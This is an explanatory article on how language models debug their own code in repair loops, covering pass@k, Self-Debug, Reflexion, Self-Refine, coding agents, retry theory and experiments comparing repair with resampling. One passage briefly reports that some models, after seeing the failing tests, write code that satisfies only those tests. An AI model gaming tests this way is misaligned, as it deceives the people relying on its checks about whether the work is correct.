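# Recursive self-debugging by language models and the risk it adds to automated attack tools

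## What self-debugging is and where it came from

Self-debugging is a method in which a language model, a program trained to continue text, writes code and then corrects it. The model writes a program, something checks it, and the model uses the result to rewrite the program. This cycle repeats until the program passes the check or the model reaches its limit on attempts. Researchers first tried self-debugging on small programming exercises, and by 2026 commercial coding tools ordinarily worked this way. Tools that attack computer systems can use the same cycle to repair an exploit, which is a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control.

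The baseline for the method is a *single generation*, meaning one response to one prompt. The model may reason at length within that response, but it receives no outside results before the response ends, so it cannot find out whether its program runs. In a *repair loop*, the model produces an output, and a *verifier*, such as a test suite, a compiler or a proof checker, accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives *feedback*, diagnoses the failure and revises the output. Feedback is whatever the model sees about the failure, such as an error message, a failing test, a record of the program's execution or a written critique. The same test run often provides both the verifier's decision and the feedback, but some verifiers return only "wrong", and a model can write a critique when no verifier has run.

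The simplest alternative to repair is *resampling*, which means discarding the failed attempt and giving the model only the original problem again. A language model's output is partly random, so a second attempt usually differs from the first. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured how much resampling helps. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (a unit test compares a function's result with the expected one). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem, and produced at least one passing program for 70.2% of them with 100 samples per problem.

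The usual measure for such results is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. To estimate it, the researchers drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible draws that contain no correct program. If 2 samples out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 49% for the same counts and underestimates pass@k on average.

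A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick a correct program out of the k samples. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the unit tests to choose among 100 samples, but only 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability. They describe sampling plus tests as an approximation of how programmers work through successive bug fixes, though it is a loose one because resampling doesn't use any information about the bug.

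### One repair loop, step by step

Take a small task. The specification asks for a Python function `median(numbers)` that returns the middle value of a non-empty list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Two tests come with it:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The specification and the tests are the only text that enters the model at first. Suppose it answers with this program:

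```python
def median(numbers):
    middle = len(numbers) // 2
    return numbers[middle]
```

An ordinary piece of software, the test runner, executes the program. The first test fails, because the function returns 1 and the test expects 2. The software around the model now assembles a second prompt from the specification, the tests, the faulty program and the report of the failure. From this the model writes a diagnosis (the function takes the item in the middle position without sorting the list) and a revision:

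```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

The first test passes, but the second fails because the function returns 3 instead of 2.5. A third prompt includes everything so far plus the new failure, and the model concludes that a list of even length has two middle values and the function returns only the upper one.

```python
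def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

Both tests pass and the loop stops. The traffic in and out of the model looked like this:

| Call | Text that enters the model | Text that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specification and tests | First program |
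| 2 | All of the above, the first program, the first failure report | First diagnosis, second program |
| 3 | All of the above, the first diagnosis, the second program, the second failure report | Second diagnosis, third program |

If the suite had contained only the first test, the loop would have stopped one round earlier, with a function that gives the wrong result for most lists of even length. That would have been a *false pass*, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A higher limit on rounds would not have helped, because the loop stops once a program passes.

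### What "recursive" means here

The right-hand column of the table keeps moving into the middle one. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, give this step a formula:

y(t+1) = M(p ‖ x ‖ y(0) ‖ fb(0) ‖ … ‖ y(t) ‖ fb(t))

M is the model, p the instruction to refine, x the task, each y an output and each fb the feedback on it. The double bars join pieces of text end to end. "Recursive" here means only that each new output becomes part of the input that produces the next one, a process a programmer might call iterative. The model has no memory of its first attempt in the second round, so the surrounding software pastes that attempt into the prompt.

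The word "recursive" can lead readers to confuse self-debugging with recursive self-improvement, the hypothetical process in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which designs another in turn. A repair loop changes neither the model's source code nor its weights, the numbers fixed during training that determine how it responds. Because the loop corrected the `median` function without changing the model, the model might well make the same mistake again in a fresh session with the same specification.

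Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use this distinction as the main division in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Bounded self-refinement, as they call it, improves a system against a fixed, outside standard, while open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the standard by which it counts as better. Nearly all the papers they surveyed are on the bounded side. They sort the cases in between by how long the improvement lasts. A repaired output is gone when the session ends, while changes to the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and stopping rules, can build up indefinitely. Some agents edit their own harness. Developers can also train a model on programs that a loop has repaired, which changes the model's weights, but the loop does not need this separate step.

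### From program repair to coding agents

The idea of automatically fixing programs until they pass their tests is much older than language models. *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018) traces the first case to the mid-1990s, when Stumptner and Wotawa repaired programs in a toy language against a set of test cases. The best-known system of this kind, GenProg, came from the University of Virginia. It worked on large C programs by deleting, adding or replacing code, and it took any new code from elsewhere in the same program. A patch had to pass the test that exposed the bug without breaking any test that already passed. GenProg's largest evaluation reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, a result other researchers later questioned. A later system, Prophet, learned from programmers' past changes which patches were likely to be right, and found correct repairs for 15 of 69 real defects.

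These systems already had a verifier and retried after failures, but they had no step that described the cause of a failure in words, and most of them started from a program that a person had written. *Synthesize, Execute and Debug* (Gupta, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) combined repair with automatic program writing. One neural network, the synthesizer, wrote a program from five examples of inputs and outputs. If the program failed on the examples, a second network, the debugger, edited it by keeping, deleting, inserting or replacing one symbol at a time. The paper tested this method on Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. A program counted as correct only if it also passed a sixth, hidden example.

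When the synthesizer wrote a single candidate program, 39.0% of the final programs were wrong. Letting the debugger make up to 100 steps of edits reduced that to 16.1%. Without a debugger, the same synthesizer still got 22.0% wrong when it kept 32 candidates in play as it wrote. Repairing one program therefore worked better than searching more widely for a correct one, at least on this task and with these small networks. The debugger needed special training because a good synthesizer makes too few mistakes for a debugger to learn much from. The researchers first had to damage correct programs at random and train the debugger to restore them.

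Large language models removed that requirement. In 2023 three groups showed that one general model, given instructions and a few examples in its prompt, could write, criticise and revise its own output without further training.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Debug, the method closest to ordinary debugging. In each round, the model generates code, explains it and receives feedback on whether it is correct, which may include unit test results. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that the code is correct or when the rounds run out. Where there are no tests, the model works from its own explanation. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging, after the habit of explaining code line by line to a toy. In one example, the model must write a database query to find customers who have both an order on the road and an order already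 shipped. Its first query returns customers with either kind of order. Its second looks for a single order in both states at once and returns an empty table. Its third finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those who appear in both. Self-Debug raised accuracy by up to 12% on tasks with unit tests.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps less of the failed attempt. One model acts, an evaluator scores the result, and another model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The next attempt starts over with the reflections in the prompt, which puts Reflexion somewhere between repair and resampling. The researchers usually kept only the last one to three reflections, because a model can read only so much text at once. On 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else, an agent that only restarted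 after failures stopped improving after six or seven trials. The agent with reflections completed 130 of the tasks within 12 trials.

Self-Refine, the source of the formula above, is the purest version, because the same model writes, criticises and revises, and no outside check is required. Revision guided only by the model's own judgement is called *intrinsic self-correction*. Madaan and colleagues found large gains on tasks judged by preference, such as writing a more engaging reply in a conversation. On mathematics problems the gain was at most 0.2 percentage points. The feedback from the model behind ChatGPT was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, so there was usually nothing to revise. Extra rounds do little to help when the feedback misses the error, but the gain rose above 5% when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong.

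The phrase "recursively debug" reached a wide public in the same spring through Auto-GPT, a hobbyist program that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop in which the model wrote its own next instructions. The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* called this "self-prompting". On 1 April Richards announced that the program could now write and run code, which allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". In the video that came with the post, as Digital Trends' *Auto-GPT* describes it, the program read a sample file with a simple mathematical function, added tests, ran them, found a misspelling of the word "radius", corrected it and ran the tests again. This took about a minute, though a person could have fixed the mistake in seconds. The video showed a real repair loop, so "recursively debug" was a fair description.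 It did not show self-improvement, because Auto-GPT improved only the sample file and left GPT-4 unchanged.

Meanwhile, programmers were using the loop in real projects. Stack Overflow's *Self-healing code is the future of software development* (2023) describes a plugin by the developer Calvin Hoenes that ran whenever a project failed to build. It sent the code and the error to a model, saved the model's fix and ran the build again. Hoenes wanted people to supervise it for the foreseeable future. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes a similar shift in research, from early single-prompt experiments to a range of designs that differ in who or what controls the repair loop.

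By 2026 the self-debugging loop had become part of the *agent*, a language model that uses tools repeatedly and chooses each action based on the results of the last. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work of its coding agent, Claude Code, into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results, for instance by running tests. OpenAI reused the name Codex for its own coding agent, and Bolin (2026) opened a series of engineering posts about it with an account of the loop, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) adds that the software also has to manage how much of the growing record the model sees. Reflexion had handled the same problem by capping the number of stored reflections. More than two million people a week were using Codex by March 2026.

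These agents differ from the `median` example in how the loop ends. In that example, the test results determined when to stop. In Claude Code's basic mode, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, work stops when the model judges that it has finished the task or needs more information. Test results inform that judgement only if tests exist and the agent runs them.

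## What probability and computation theory predict about retrying

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect verifier recognises a correct answer. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for this problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the model needs 1/p attempts on average. With p = 10%, it has a 65% chance of success within 10 attempts and a 99.997% chance within 100.

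The formula applies to one problem at a time, but a benchmark mixes problems with different values of p. Take 100 problems with an average p of 10%. If p is 10% for all of them, the model solves about 65 within 10 attempts. If p is 91% for ten problems and 1% for the other ninety, the average is still 10%, but the model solves only about 19 within 10 attempts and 67 within 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in results on mathematics problems and on attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. The chance of success on each problem approached 100% exponentially, but the average across problems improved much more slowly because some problems had a tiny p. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not show this slowdown because it had no comparable set of very hard cases.

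Resampling is the baseline for judging repair. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, and r the chance that a revision fixes a failed one. Repair does better per attempt if r is larger than p. A revision also needs a longer prompt, so a fair comparison measures r and p per unit of compute. The main theoretical reason to expect r to be larger is that a failed attempt is often mostly right.

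### Solutions made of parts

Suppose a solution has n parts and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. A single generation is then entirely correct with probability q^n. For n = 20 and q = 0.9, that is about 12%. Resampling needs 8.2 complete attempts on average, each with 20 parts, so the model generates about 164 parts. If a verifier checks each part as soon as the model has written it, and the model redoes only the wrong ones, each part takes 1/q = 1.11 tries and the total is about 22. In general the two costs are n/q^n and n/q, and they separate quickly as n grows:

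| Parts (q = 0.9) | Chance that a single generation is correct | Parts generated when resampling the whole | Parts generated when redoing one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 12% | 164 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.8 million | 111 |

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. Their model writes D random binary digits, and only a string of zeros is acceptable. On average, resampling whole strings takes D·2^D calls to the model, while checking digit by digit takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls versus 40.

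The saving depends on being able to check each part before the whole is finished. Botta and colleagues assume a perfect process verifier, which determines whether a partial output can still be completed into an acceptable one. That can be as hard as solving the problem itself. For example, one version of the knapsack problem is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a target. A finished selection is easy to check by addition, but no known fast method can always determine whether a partial selection can still reach the target. Botta and colleagues use this problem to prove that generating an output can be NP-hard even when checking it is easy. Software tests often have a similar limitation because they run on a complete function and show that it failed without locating the fault. Correctly diagnosing the faulty part recovers some of the saving, though a wrong diagnosis wastes a round.

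The calculation also assumes that a fix breaks nothing else. Suppose each successful fix breaks b other parts on average. The first draft in the example has two faulty parts on average. Fixing them creates 2b new faults, fixing those creates 2b² more, and so on, for a total of 2/(1 − b) fixes. The number of part-generations rises from 22 to about 24 if b = 0.5 and to 42 if b = 0.9, and it grows without limit as b approaches 1. Moderate damage therefore adds little work, but the model may never finish a program in which nearly every fix causes another fault.

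Checks on partial work can be wrong or late, and Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show how these errors build up over long outputs. In one of their examples, the goal is a string of 0s and 1s that favours 1s, but the score of a partial string ignores its latest digit. A method that only moves forward can't use the score to choose that digit, so it does no better than an unguided model. A method that can go back can use the score to check the previous digit and delete it if it was a bad choice. Rohatgi and colleagues built an algorithm that sometimes backtracks, and proved that for a broad class of scoring errors its results do not get worse as outputs get longer. Repair loops also often receive feedback late, when a test exposes a mistake the model made many lines earlier.

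Where no verifier exists for single steps, agreement between samples can replace it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A small OpenAI model generated each move several times, and the system accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of every alternative. If the model is right with probability p > 0.5 and there is only one rival answer, the vote is right with probability

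1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The lead in votes that an answer needs, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows as s·ln s. However, it grows exponentially with the number of steps that each call to the model has to cover. With a lead of three votes, the system completed the whole puzzle without an error. It also discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, which were more likely to be wrong. The prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so this tested whether the system could carry out a known plan. Voting would not help on a step where the model's most common answer is wrong.

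### When a revision can spoil a correct answer

Without a reliable verifier, a model may also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe this with two states, right and wrong. In each round, a right answer stays right with probability CL (the "confidence level") and a wrong answer becomes right with probability CS (the "critique score"). If A(t) is the accuracy after t rounds, then

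A(t) = CL·A(t − 1) + CS·(1 − A(t − 1))

Accuracy stops changing when the answers lost in a round equal the answers gained. Setting A(t) and A(t − 1) to the same value U gives

U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting U from both sides of the first equation shows that the distance to U shrinks by the factor CL − CS in each round, which leads to

A(t) = U − (CL − CS)^t · (U − A(0))

With CL = 95% and CS = 20%, U is 80%, and accuracy approaches that value from any starting point. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 65%, 69% and 72% over three rounds and never passes 80%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round and 85.6% after two.

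Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They estimated CL and CS from one round of revision, and their predictions for later rounds closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. Llama's accuracy moved towards the same level from each starting value they set between 0% and 100%. Asking Llama "Are you sure?" lowered that level so far that revision reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems. These older models mostly revised without outside feedback, so their CL and CS values are a poor guide to current coding agents.

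A verifier that protects every right answer makes CL equal to 1. The ceiling becomes CS/CS, or 100%, and the formula turns into

A(t) = 1 − (1 − CS)^t · (1 − A(0))

With CS still at 20%, the model that started at 60% now reaches 87% after five rounds and 96% after ten. The whole improvement comes from keeping right answers, which the surrounding software can do by stopping when the tests pass. The formula has the same form as the one for independent attempts, with CS in place of p.

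### Why measured repair rates fall

If CS were constant, each round would repair the same share of the remaining failures. In practice the share usually drops, and *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) fits the drop with an exponential curve. The drop can appear even if nothing about the model or any problem changes, so it does not by itself show that the model gets worse at debugging as the session goes on.

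Imagine 100 failing problems. The model has a 60% chance per round of fixing each problem in one half, and it can never fix those in the other half.

| Round | Problems still failing | Of these, fixable | Repaired in this round | Measured repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 12 | 17% |
| 3 | 58 | 8 | 4.8 | 8% |

The chance of fixing a fixable problem stays at 60%, but the measured rate falls because impossible problems make up a growing share of the pool as the fixable ones are solved. This selection effect would produce a similar decline under resampling. Real deterioration may also happen, for instance when a model keeps patching a design that cannot work, but a falling average is not enough to tell the two apart. Running the loop several times on the same problems helps by showing how much the problems differ.

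The same difficulty arises in research on agents that do long tasks. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. Success would then fall exponentially with task length, as q^n does, and the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. In February 2026 Ord revised this view, concluding that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

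Zhao studied repeated runs in data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, had found that an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao found no evidence of a declining risk. For five leading models in one set of data, the results pointed to a rising risk, under assumptions that the data could not confirm. The agreement between runs is more useful for understanding retrying, because it means an agent that has failed a task is more likely to fail it again than its average success rate suggests.

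### What false passes do

False passes change the calculation more than any of these complications. Let f be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and suppose it accepts every correct one. On each attempt, the loop ends with a correct output with probability p and with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

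p / (p + (1 − p)f)

For a hard problem with p = 1% and f = 5%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%, and the loop stops after about 17 attempts on average. Allowing more attempts makes the loop more likely to accept an output, but it doesn't change this share, because the formula doesn't include the number of attempts. For 90% of accepted outputs to be correct, the false-pass rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. On an easier problem with p = 50%, the original 5% rate would be good enough, since 95% of accepted outputs would be correct.

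Repair can improve this ratio by raising the chance of a correct output. If feedback raises that chance from 1% to 20% per revision and f stays at 5%, 83% of accepted revisions are correct. But f may rise, because a model that sees the failing tests can write code that satisfies only those tests, as some models have done.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how false passes affect resampling on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of Python problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. Weaker models produced more false passes. For some of these models, even unlimited resampling could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o.

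Stroebl and colleagues also explain why the risk grows with each rejection. In their model, a problem is either easy or hard, and each failure makes it more likely to be hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put 58% of problems in the easy group, where the model is right 87% of the time, and 42% in the hard group, where it is right 13% of the time. The verifier accepts a quarter of wrong programs. A program that passes is then correct 84% of the time if the first pass comes on the first attempt, 58% if it comes on the second, and 42% if it comes on the third. When they assumed that a wrong program that passed did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free.

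### How a counterexample narrows the search

Resampling uses only the verdict on an attempt, whereas feedback can also rule out many wrong answers the model has not yet tried. Counterexample-guided synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the 2000s to write programs automatically, is a precise example. A synthesizer proposes a program that gives the right output on every example collected so far. A verifier then searches all possible inputs for one on which the program fails. If it finds one, it adds that input and the correct output to the examples, which rules out every other program that fails on that input, and the synthesizer tries again. If no such input exists, the program is correct.

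Suppose the program has to answer "yes" when a number x is at least c, where c is an unknown whole number from 1 to 1,024. If the verifier returns only "wrong", each failure excludes one value of c, and the search may take more than a thousand guesses. Now suppose the synthesizer guesses 512 and the verifier returns a counterexample showing that the correct answer for x = 600 is "no". This excludes every value of c up to 600. A synthesizer that always guesses the middle of the remaining range finds c after at most 10 wrong guesses.

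The method never proposes the same wrong program twice, so it must finish if the number of possible programs is finite. A language model in a repair loop has no such guarantee, because it can reintroduce a bug that an earlier revision fixed. A wrong program can also pass an ordinary test suite, which covers only some of the possible inputs. The surrounding software can restore part of the guarantee by rerunning every earlier test on each revision, and it can reduce false passes by searching for new failing inputs.

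### Computation beyond one pass

Probability theory takes p as given, while computation theory covers which problems a model could solve at all, given enough steps. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token. If a transformer has to answer at once, the number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare such transformers with circuits of fixed depth. Producing intermediate tokens before the answer relaxes the limit, because each token becomes input for the next. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer can perform T operations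 in sequence if it takes T intermediate steps, provided some widely believed conjectures are true.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of steps to ordinary computing time. Let TIME(t(n)) be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps on an input of length n. Let CoT(t(n)) be the problems that transformers can solve with about t(n) intermediate tokens. For t(n) at least as large as n, and ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

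TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026) that allowing more steps always makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable, for example when the budget rises from t(n) to t(n)^1.01.

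These theorems do not show that a repair loop can compute more than a single generation. They compare answering immediately with writing intermediate text first, and a single generation may already contain many thousands of intermediate tokens. They also concern what some transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may never find. The proofs by Le and colleagues let numerical precision grow with the length of the computation, but a real model's precision is fixed.

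External memory makes a clearer difference, because real models can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) notes that a deterministic model with this limit is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Schuurmans connected an existing Google model, with its weights unchanged, to a memory it could read and write, and showed that the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that ordinary software outside the model did part of the computation. It shows that a model can simulate a universal machine without that help, by following 2,027 small rewriting rules, if it can keep generating text indefinitely. A coding agent that saves its work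 in files has something like Schuurmans's external memory, so the length of its prompt need not limit the size of its project. However, universality does not guarantee that the agent will find the right program to write.

Running a program also gives a model information it could not compute from its prompt in any number of steps, such as which version of a library is installed or how an undocumented service responds to a request.

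## Experiments that compare repair with fresh attempts

The theory does not settle whether a revision is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt that uses the same amount of computation. Many experiments report only the *repair gain*, the percentage-point rise in the share of problems solved between the first attempt and the last repair round. This gain is hard to interpret because a second attempt helps even if the model never sees what went wrong. A *budget-matched comparison* accounts for this by allowing the same number of samples or tokens for repair as for fresh attempts.

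### The first repair gains

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested Self-Debug on four models that are now outdated: Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters. They used three tasks. In TransCoder, the model translates 560 C++ functions into Python, with ten unit tests for each. From MBPP, they used 500 short Python problems with three tests each. The model saw one test, and the other two were kept hidden for the final scoring. Spider requires database queries and has no tests, so the model had to judge its own queries.

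The researchers varied the feedback. The simplest version indicated only whether the program was right or wrong. Richer versions added unit test results, the model's line-by-line explanation of its code, or an execution trace that the model wrote itself. The loop could run for ten rounds, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

| Task and model | First program | Right or wrong only | With test results | With explanation as well |
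|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4% | 89.3% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4% | 68.2% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 78.8% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| Spider, Codex | 81.3% | 81.3% | no tests | 84.1% |
| Spider, GPT-4 | 73.2% | 73.4% | no tests | 73.6% |

Where tests existed, most of Codex's gain came from simply being told whether its program was correct. But on TransCoder, GPT-4 gained 3.6 points from that verdict and another 7.9 from seeing the test results. The gains shrank when the researchers stopped running the code and left the model to judge it. GPT-4 then gained at most 1.1 points on TransCoder and 3.6 on MBPP, because it tended to be overconfident in its first program.

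The repairs fit the theoretical argument that a failed attempt is often mostly right. On the two tasks with tests, 60–70% of the successful repairs fixed programs that were already close to correct but gave a wrong output. Over 10% of the initial MBPP programs needed only a different argument order or type.

Chen and colleagues also claimed that debugging saves samples. On Spider, one first draft plus debugging was as accurate as choosing among 16 samples, and debugging after eight samples beat choosing among 32. On TransCoder, one debugged draft beat five samples and came close to ten. These comparisons count only the initial programs, so they don't match token budgets. They leave out the text generated during debugging, which in a full round on Spider includes explaining the question, explaining the query and comparing the two. The Spider baseline was also handicapped by having no tests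 to identify a correct query. It chose the query whose result was most common among the samples, so it could miss a correct one that it had already generated.

### Counting the cost of repair

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, counted every program that repair produced. They treated repair as a tree with the problem at its root. The model first writes n independent drafts. If none passes, it writes m revisions of each draft, each with its own explanation of the error. The full tree contains n + n·m programs, so they compared it with pass@k for k = n + n·m. For example, ten drafts with one revision each make 20 programs, and two drafts with ten revisions each make 22.

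Because generating separate trees of every shape would have taken too much computation, the researchers generated one large tree for each problem, with 50 drafts and 25 revisions of each failed draft. They then averaged the results over 1,000 smaller trees drawn at random from it. They used HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges at introductory, interview and competition level. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model from Meta.

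For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one revision each solved 5% more problems than 20 fresh attempts, while two drafts with ten revisions each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh attempts. The best combination of drafts and revisions solved 8% more than fresh attempts alone. GPT-3.5 barely gained from revision on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of drafts. On HumanEval, revision improved on fresh attempts by at most 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5, which was already solving nearly every problem.

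More first drafts consistently helped, but extra revisions per draft seldom improved results enough to justify the added computation. Olausson and colleagues explain that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one close enough to a correct program to be fixable. Their trees stop after one round of revision, so the 0.97 result describes ten alternative fixes for the same draft and provides little evidence about ten successive rounds in which each revision starts from the last.

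The researchers could not predict which problems would favour repair, because the same things that make a problem hard to solve also make a failed program hard to fix. The share of revisions that passed fell steeply with difficulty:

| Model on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, own feedback | 13.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5, feedback from GPT-4 | 29.1% | 11.2% | 3.3% |
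| GPT-4, own feedback | 28.8% | 8.7% | 8.6% |

Fresh attempts also succeed less often on harder problems, so repair can still be the better option when its success rate falls. The advantage of repair over fresh attempts grew with difficulty for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reaching 34% for GPT-3.5 on competition-level problems, but shrank for Code Llama.

A budget counted in programs slightly favors repair because it leaves out the tokens used for explanations. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a budget counted in tokens and found the same broad pattern. Repair did somewhat worse when they imitated a chat assistant user who tries to fix one program for a while before starting over.

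The table also shows their test of what limits repair. GPT-4's explanations more than doubled GPT-3.5's success at fixing its own programs. On HumanEval, Code Llama's success rate rose from 9.1% with its own feedback to 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. At every budget, the weaker model did better with a stronger model's feedback than by resampling or repairing unaided, although the budget did not include the higher cost of running the stronger model. The weaker models could evidently write many of the fixes once something else had found the fault.

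A final experiment replaced GPT-4's explanations of its failed programs with human ones. Sixteen participants, all but one of them graduate students, explained the faults in 40 programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 revisions for each explanation. The share of revisions that passed was 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On competition-level problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

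The overall figures mostly reflect easy problems, since 14 of the 20 tasks were introductory. The participants also saw two of GPT-4's explanations for each program before writing their own, so the human rate reflects people working with GPT-4's suggestions. Even so, better diagnosis clearly improved repair, and GPT-4 in 2023 was poor at diagnosing faults in its own code.

### Newer models over five attempts

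*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested a plain repair loop on seven models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote a program. If the program failed, the model received the error message and could revise up to four times. The problems were the 164 in HumanEval and 257 from a cleaned-up version of MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval, first draft | After four repairs | Repair gain | MBPP, first draft | After four repairs | Repair gain |
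|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 9.8 | 55.6% | 71.6% | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 10.4 | 67.7% | 90.7% | 23.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 14.0 | 65.4% | 83.3% | 17.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 93.9% | 6.7 | 72.0% | 92.6% | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 4.9 | 70.8% | 88.3% | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 96.3% | 9.8 | 63.8% | 93.8% | 30.0 |
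| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 90.2% | 17.1 | 66.5% | 92.2% | 25.7 |

Every model improved on both benchmarks, and the first two repair rounds produced 76–95% of the gain. That is a better record than the 2023 models had, but part of the gain is artificial.

The first is that the error messages came from the same tests that decided the final score, so no hidden tests could catch false passes. Chen and colleagues had guarded against this on MBPP by hiding two of the three tests.

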